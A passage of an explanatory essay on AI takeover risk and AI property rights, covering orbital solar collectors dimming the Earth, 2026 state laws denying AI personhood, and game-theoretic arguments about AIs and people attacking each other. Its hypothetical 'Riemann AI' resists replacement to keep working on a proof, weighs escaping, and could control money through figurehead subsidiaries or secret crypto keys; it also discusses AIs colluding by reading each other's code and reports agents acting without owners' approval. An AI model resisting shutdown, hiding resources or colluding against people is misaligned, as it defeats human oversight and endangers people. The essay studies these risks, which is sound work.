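Moving industry into space would take most of this heat off the Earth, as long as the AI didn't send much of the power back. In orbit, an AI can add surfaces that radiate heat as it adds computers, whereas the Earth's surface has a fixed size. Drescher also points out that the Earth's fuel wouldn't last. Fusing all the deuterium in the oceans, the usual fuel for fusion, would release only as much energy as the Sun gives off in about half a day. An AI that wanted to keep growing would therefore eventually go into space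 for its own purposes, but people need it to go before it has ruined the climate.

### Collectors around the Sun

Once the AI's industry was in space, it might block people's sunlight. Drescher considers a cloud of mirrors at Mercury's distance from the Sun and compares two ways to keep the Earth lit. The AI could leave a ring permanently empty, so that no mirror ever passes between the Earth and the Sun. Or it could fit the mirrors with engines and have each one move aside when it would block the Earth's light, which leaves a small gap that follows the Earth around its orbit.

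The ring takes up much more area than the moving gap because the AI has to keep Earth's whole yearly path clear, even though Earth is in only one place at a time. Drescher puts the ring at about 4 parts in 100,000 of the area and the gap at about 5 parts in ten billion. If the Riemann AI needed the Sun for a thousand years, it would lose the same few seconds as before with the gap and about two weeks with the ring.

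Both figures are calculated as if the Sun were a point, which makes the openings look too small. The Sun is more than a hundred times as wide as the Earth, so the beam of sunlight that reaches us is still about 860,000 kilometres across at Mercury's distance. A gap wide enough for the whole beam takes up about 1.4 parts in 100,000 of the area, and a ring about 0.7%. The gap would then delay the proof by five days and the ring by more than seven years.

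A moving gap would still lose the AI hundreds of times less sunlight than a ring. Most of the light that passes through the gap misses the Earth, and the AI could catch much of that with a second layer of mirrors further out. This would bring the loss back towards Yudkowsky's figure. But somebody would have to keep the engines and extra mirrors working. Drescher warns that if the AI stopped replacing mirrors that failed or drifted, the cloud would slowly start to block the Earth's light. The AI would therefore have to go on caring about people for as long as they needed the Sun.

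The AI would also have to keep its waste heat from overheating the Earth. Mirrors and computers that used all the Sun's light would eventually radiate about the same amount of power as infrared. If they radiated it evenly in all directions, the Earth would receive almost as much energy from them as it now gets from the Sun. If the AI also left a gap for sunlight to reach the Earth, the planet would receive roughly twice as much energy as today and become far too hot. The AI would need to aim the heat elsewhere or shade the Earth from it.

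Without a gap to let sunlight through, plants would stop growing. Drescher expects the Earth's surface to freeze within months and the oceans over centuries. The Earth might stay warm if enough infrared reached it, but crops would still fail.

People would have little warning of the loss of sunlight. Drescher uses a 2013 design by Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, in which machines take Mercury apart to build solar collectors. Each batch of collectors provides the power to mine and launch the next, so the work speeds up, and the project takes 31 years. The sunlight reaching Earth hardly changes for the first 27 years and has dropped by only a few per cent after 28. Most of the loss comes in the last two or three years.

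If the area of an AI's solar collectors tripled every year and fully covered the Sun in year 31, they would block a third of its light in year 30, a ninth in year 29 and about 4% in year 28. People who waited for the Sun to dim before objecting would face an AI that had been building in space for nearly three decades.

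## Should an AI be allowed to own money?

An AI that ended up with an industry in space would probably have started by buying things on Earth, while people still made the laws. Those laws could let it own what it earned or forbid it to own anything. Some writers think ownership would give an AI a reason to stay peaceful, while others fear it could use its wealth to start a conflict. The case for ownership is strong only while people have something an AI wants to buy. In practice, who can transfer the money may also matter more than who owns it.

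### The law in late 2026

A legal person is anyone or anything that can own property, make contracts and sue in its own name. Companies are legal persons, but AI systems aren't, at least in the United States, and no other country appears to treat them as owners. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) explains that an AI, like other software, is the property of the company that creates it. The Riemann AI's $40 million therefore belongs to the company. If the company promised the AI a share, it could break the promise, and the AI couldn't sue.

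AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) lists four American states that have banned legal personhood for AI: Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023, Utah in 2024 and, most recently, Tennessee. Tennessee's bill passed the state Senate by 26 votes to 6 and the House by 93 to 2, according to AI Law Wiki's *News State AI Legislation Week April 24 2026* (2026). Oklahoma's House passed a similar bill by 94 to 2 in March 2026, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026).

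The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would declare AI systems nonsentient and prohibit them from obtaining legal personhood. The Missouri House of Representatives' *HB 1769* would also exclude them from the state's definition of a "person". A second Missouri bill, *HB 2286*, would forbid government bodies from recognising legal personhood in an AI, a plant, a body of water or the weather. According to AI Frontiers, recent bills in Missouri, Ohio and Wisconsin would explicitly bar an AI from owning property or holding corporate office.

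These laws change little for now, because AIs had no rights to lose. According to AI Frontiers, their main effect is to stop judges from recognising an AI as a person. The Regulatory Review objects that such laws close the question permanently. That seems overstated, since a later legislature could repeal them, but repeal might come too slowly if AI advanced quickly.

If an AI causes harm, a person or company has to answer for it. Assigning responsibility is difficult when the AI acts independently and nobody can show that a particular human was careless. Making the AI a legal person would give victims somebody to sue, but it might also let the company escape liability. An interviewee in Straight Arrow News' *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight* says a parent company's liability would depend partly on whether the AI had acted within the parent's expectations. A company could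 then profit from an AI's risky trades and leave the victims to sue an AI that has no money.

### Control without ownership

An AI can control money that it doesn't own. Suppose the Riemann AI's maker sets up a subsidiary with one human director and lets the AI make every decision. The subsidiary is a legal person, so it can hold the account, sign leases and hire staff. The director can overrule the AI, but has no real control if they approve 400 payments a day without reading them. AI Frontiers points out that the bans don't address whether something that isn't a person may run a company. Even a rule against AI directors wouldn't cover an AI that only advised a human director who always followed its advice.

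An AI doesn't need a company to hold cryptocurrency. Each account has a private key, a long secret number, and the network accepts any payment signed with the right key, no matter who signed it. The OpenAI model that spent somebody else's test tokens needed only a key that was already public. An AI that created its own key and kept it secret could hold coins that nobody else could move. A court might rule that the coins belonged to the company, but somebody would still have to get the key to move them.

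The AI would also have to spend the coins, but few landowners or power companies accept cryptocurrency. Exchanges that turn it into dollars usually ask customers to prove who they are. The AI could pay a person to open an account for it, but that person could steal the money or tell the police. Banks and exchanges are therefore a good place to look for money that an AI controls.

Banks have started to restrict AI agents, though mainly to protect customers. According to the investment publisher Banyan Hill, several large American banks found agents in customers' accounts in the autumn of 2026. Most of the customers had given the agents access, often against the bank's rules, but some agents seemed to do things their owners hadn't approved. One reportedly called a bank to complain about an account without asking its owner. Morgan Stanley began blocking outside agents, and JPMorgan, Bank of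 America and Citi restricted them. JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said on 13 October that giving any outside agent access was "just too risky for clients and for JPMorgan".

Banks are also considering letting agents view an account but not move money. That would help against an agent that misunderstood its owner. It wouldn't stop an AI that ran a company with its own account, because the bank would see only ordinary payments by a customer.

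### Why both sides might strike first

Salib and Goldstein, a law professor and a philosopher, argue that denying AIs rights makes violence more likely. They consider AIs of "moderate power", which people can't reliably control but could still defeat in a fight.

Suppose the Riemann AI has reached this point and cares about the proof for its own sake. The company would rather replace it, since an AI that shares 80% of its owner's goals is worth more than one that shares 40%. The AI has a reason to resist, because it can't finish the proof once it's replaced. If it resists, the police and the government will probably help the company, so the AI has a reason to act against them too. Neither side wants to stop halfway, because the other might recover and strike back.

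Salib and Goldstein treat this as a game between two players, people and the AI. Each can attack, which means trying to disable the other permanently, or leave the other alone. They chose the payoffs to illustrate the argument:

| | AI attacks | AI leaves people alone |
|---|---|---|
| People attack | 1,000 each | People 5,000, AI 0 |
| People leave the AI alone | People 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

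If the AI attacks, people get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by waiting. If the AI waits, they get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by waiting. Attacking is better for them in both cases, and the same is true for the AI. So both attack and get 1,000 each, although they would get 3,000 each if both waited. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Threatening the AI with punishment doesn't help, because it already expects people to switch it off. Promising never to switch it off doesn't help much either, since people could break the promise once they had a stronger AI on their side. If the two sides signed a peace treaty and one of them broke it and won, no court would be left to enforce it.

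The result depends on the assumption that each side is better off attacking, even when the other is peaceful. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other payoffs are possible, and say they chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest case to solve. If the Riemann AI would rather work on its proof than fight people who left it alone, it might keep the peace even if it had no rights.

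### What contracts would change

Salib and Goldstein would give AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue anyone who harms them. The Riemann AI could then design a vaccine in return for 1,000 hours of computing time. A court can enforce a deal this size because the court will still exist if one side cheats. The AI also needs property rights, because without them its owner could take the computing time back.

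In their model, each honest deal is worth 3 to each side. A successful attack is worth 5,000 to the winner, but it can happen only once, while trade can continue. After 1,667 deals, each side has earned 5,001, so both do better by keeping the peace if they expect to make at least that many deals.

Salib and Goldstein leave out impatience, and suggest that including it would generally just mean more deals were needed. But for an impatient AI, no number of deals may be enough. If γ is its discount factor from one deal to the next, an endless series of deals is worth 3/(1 − γ), which reaches 5,000 only when

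γ ≥ 1 − 3/5,000 = 0.9994.

With one deal a day, an AI would need a yearly discount factor of about 0.8, which a fairly patient AI would have. With one deal a year, an AI with a yearly discount factor of 0.9 would value the whole series of deals at only 30. So rights would keep the peace only if people and AIs traded a lot compared with what either could seize.

The model also sets the attacker's total at 5,000 however long it has traded first, as though it had to give back its earlier profits. In Salib and Goldstein's worked example, which has three rounds, trading earns 4 a round, or 12 in all, and an attack earns 10. But an AI that traded twice and then attacked would keep its 8 and end up with 18. People are therefore protected only while future trade is worth more to the AI than an attack. Salib and Goldstein say that cooperation requires a game with no fixed end, but an AI that could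 predict when robots would replace its last human supplier would know roughly when the game would end.

Even if trade is worth more than an attack, fear could still lead to war. Let V be what the AI expects from lasting trade, and p the chance it gives to people keeping the peace. Trade is then worth pV on average, and an attack is worth 5,000p + 1,000(1 − p). Trade is at least as good when

p ≥ 1,000/(V − 4,000).

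The AI must be about 91% sure that people won't attack if V is 5,100, but only about 17% sure if V is 10,000. This is why Salib and Goldstein want to grant rights early, to AIs that people could still exploit. Giving up the profit from exploiting them would be evidence that people meant to keep the peace.

They support their case with studies of human conflict. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded have less religious violence today. In an experiment, Israelis who got the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. These studies suggest that trade can make people less willing to fight, but they covered only humans, and an AI that grew far stronger than its trading partners would be in a very different position.

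### When people have little to sell

Salib and Goldstein accept that these rights would stop protecting people once human work was worth nothing to AIs. They think this could take a long time because of comparative advantage, though people might earn too little from their work to live on.

A lot depends on what the AI is short of. If the Riemann AI has plenty of electricity but too few chips, it might hire a technician to look after its servers, because a robot would need chips, while a technician needs only food and other things the AI can spare. But if the AI is short of electricity, it wants the energy that keeps the technician alive. Salib and Goldstein write that such an AI would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark".

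War is also wasteful, which leaves some room for a deal even if people are weak. Salib and Goldstein suppose that a war destroys 20% of all resources and that each side has an even chance of winning the rest. Each side then expects 40% from fighting, so it prefers any peaceful division that gives it more. If the AI's chance of winning rises to 95%, war is worth 76% to the AI and 4% to people. Both sides would then prefer peace only if people got between 4% and 24%.

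People could try to make war more damaging to the AI. Salib and Goldstein suggest a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips in an emergency. This would hurt an AI far more than people, who can do most things with ordinary computers. But an AI might disable the system before attacking, and a false alarm could start the war the system was meant to prevent.

### Would AIs keep the law among themselves?

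The economist Robin Hanson thinks people could keep their property and live comfortably on it, even with nothing to sell, if superior robots used the same law to settle disputes with people as they used among themselves. *Prefer Law to Values* (Hanson, 2009) compares a future full of such robots to a foreign country where you plan to retire. You would need the locals to respect your savings, but they wouldn't have to share your values or want your skills.

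*Might law save us from uncaring AI*, a later essay prompted by Hanson's claim, explains how robots could come to include people in that law. Suppose 1,000 AIs of similar strength all promise to defend anyone who is robbed. An AI that wants to rob people must persuade most of the others to join it. Any of them might report the plot, and a plotter who fails gets punished. Even if the plot would succeed, an AI might hesitate to join, because the group might next rob a minority that includes it.

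In *The case for AI property rights*, Assadi gives the example of Alaska, which has about $1 trillion of wealth that the federal government doesn't own. The other 49 states could change the Constitution and take it, but they don't. Shared equally, it would come to roughly $3,000 for each American outside Alaska, too little to justify making everyone's property less safe. Assadi argues that AIs that robbed people would likewise have to worry about being robbed next, and would find less to buy because others would stop working and investing.

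The argument fails if one AI is stronger than everyone else combined, as the later essay accepts. A reader of Hanson's post similarly objected that the law would have to prevent any single power from taking over. The argument is also weaker if there is an obvious line between those the law protects and those it doesn't. Every AI can tell people apart from AIs, so if AIs robbed only people, each AI might reasonably expect not to be robbed itself.

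Groups of humans have robbed outsiders without destroying property rights within the group. *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (Filan, 2026) discusses the British settlers in Tasmania, who took the Aboriginal people's land and killed many of them while continuing to respect one another's title deeds.

AIs might also find it easier to conspire than people do. Hadfield and Koh describe agents that can read each other's source code before deciding what to do. In theory, two such agents can cooperate even in a prisoner's dilemma played only once, because each can check that the other will cooperate if it does. A group of AIs could use this method to agree to rob people but not one another, so none of them would have to fear being robbed next. They would still have to verify that the code they were shown was the code that would run, and rivals might not want to reveal their code.

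The later essay recommends blurring the line between people and AIs as much as possible, with many kinds of AI, mixtures of humans and machines, and plenty of trade and friendship. It warns against giving the two groups different laws, which the state bans do. Salib and Goldstein's proposal would also separate them in law, though less sharply, by denying AIs rights to privacy, reproduction and self-improvement.

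### Paying an AI to cooperate

*Consider granting AIs freedom* points out that an AI with goals of its own might try to escape, or it might ask for legal freedoms such as owning property. People could make asking more attractive by paying an AI that cooperates.

Suppose the Riemann AI thinks it has a 1% chance of escaping and getting a million hours of computing time, and will otherwise get none. Trying to escape would then get it 10,000 hours on average. The company offers 20,000 hours if the AI admits that it cares about the proof for its own sake and helps engineers find out why. The AI should accept if it thinks the company is more than 50% likely to keep its promise.

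At present, the company could take the confession and delete the AI. An independent charity could hold the computing time and contract with the company to release that time on agreed terms. Both are legal persons, so a court could enforce their contract even though the AI couldn't sue. This would solve part of the problem without giving the AI any rights, as long as the AI trusted the charity.

Payment works best for an AI that wants little. If the Riemann AI hoped to get a trillion hours by escaping, even a 1% chance of success would be worth 10 billion hours to it. An AI could also invent a secret goal to collect the reward, so the company would have to pay for evidence and not just for a confession.

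### The case against ownership

The simplest objection is that wealth would give an AI power. AI Frontiers warns that an AI could use property, contracts and control of companies to gain wealth or political influence at everyone else's expense, though it adds that a powerful enough AI might do this without legal status. An AI's purchases could also raise the price of land and energy.

Salib and Goldstein describe how their proposal to give AIs rights could go wrong. A moderately powerful AI could stay peaceful while it spent its profits on becoming stronger, then attack once it no longer needed or feared people. Without rights, it would have attacked earlier, when people had some chance of winning.

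Salib and Goldstein reply that rights would at least delay a war that was otherwise almost certain, and that laws could stop the AI from using the time to arm itself. A government could forbid AIs to improve themselves without human oversight, buy weapons or invest in political influence, and make them report what they used their computers for. Fines for breaking these rules would work only on an AI with something to lose, as in Thompson's model of punishment, so they think owning property would make these laws enforceable. They would set each fine by how much the offence helped the AI escape control, even if it hadn't yet harmed anyone.

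The reply about delay holds only if war would otherwise come. If an AI would have stayed peaceful without rights, because it expected to lose or wanted only one proof, rights would give it more power without preventing any war. Salib and Goldstein argue that owning things wouldn't make an easily controlled AI dangerous, because if money were all it needed to become a threat, it could probably persuade somebody to provide it. That may be true of small sums, but persuading people to give it $40 billion is much harder than earning that much over twenty years with the help of the courts.

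Rights could also be hard to take back. Salib and Goldstein expect that people would unite against AIs after a frightening event, such as a failed attempt to seize power. But an AI that got rich lawfully might never frighten anyone. By the time people wanted to limit its wealth, millions might depend on it for wages, rent or dividends.

### Which remedies could people enforce?

Someone who accepts the case against ownership might ban it, or limit how much an AI can hold. Someone who accepts the case for it might tax AIs and attach duties to their rights. Either could also favour spreading the ownership of capital widely among people. How well each remedy works depends on how much AIs still need from people:

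| Remedy | People run the factories | Robots build robots | The AI needs nobody's consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on ownership | Banks and data centres can refuse AIs, but not easily spot companies that AIs control | Works only if nearly every country joins | Unenforceable |
| Limit on holdings | Possible if regulators can tell which accounts serve the same AI | Harder, since an AI can hold factories in many countries | Unenforceable |
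| Tax on AI income | Governments can collect it as they do from companies | Governments can still tax land and power stations within their borders | The AI pays only if it wants to |
| Wide human ownership | People can still buy shares out of their wages | Pays people well if courts enforce their claims | Lasts only if AIs respect people's property |

A ban on AIs owning money is the bluntest of these remedies. It would stop AIs from accumulating wealth openly, but a company run by an AI could get just as rich. It would also rule out controlling AIs with fines, leaving only measures such as switching them off. AI Frontiers suggests narrower bans, for example on access to bank accounts or the stock market. These would restrict the points where an AI's money enters or leaves the ordinary economy, and a government could lift them one at a time if they proved unnecessary. The most important cases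 are AIs that act through companies, so the bans would need to cover them.

A limit on holdings would let an AI own enough to have something to lose, but not enough to dominate a market. An AI could get around the limit by copying itself. If each AI could own $1 million, the Riemann AI could make 1,000 copies and hold $1 billion. Salib and Goldstein note that copies that share a goal and coordinate are best thought of as one decision-maker, so a limit should apply to all of them together. Regulators would need to know which AIs were copies, which is one reason to deny AIs privacy and an unrestricted right to reproduce.

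A tax could slow accumulation without forbidding it, but it might have to be high. If an AI earned 10% a year on its wealth and spent nothing while the economy grew by 3%, the tax would have to take 70% of its earnings to keep its wealth from growing faster than the economy. A tax that applied only to AIs that legally owned property would encourage them to work through human owners, so the tax should cover all income from automated work, no matter who owns that income.

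Wide human ownership doesn't require anyone to work out which accounts an AI controls. It also fills a gap in Hanson's argument, because the law can protect your savings only if you have some, and many people would enter his robot country with nothing. It would be easiest to arrange while people still earned wages and governments could still tax the owners of machines. Wide ownership wouldn't stop an AI from getting rich or seizing power, so people would still need to restrain AIs while they could.
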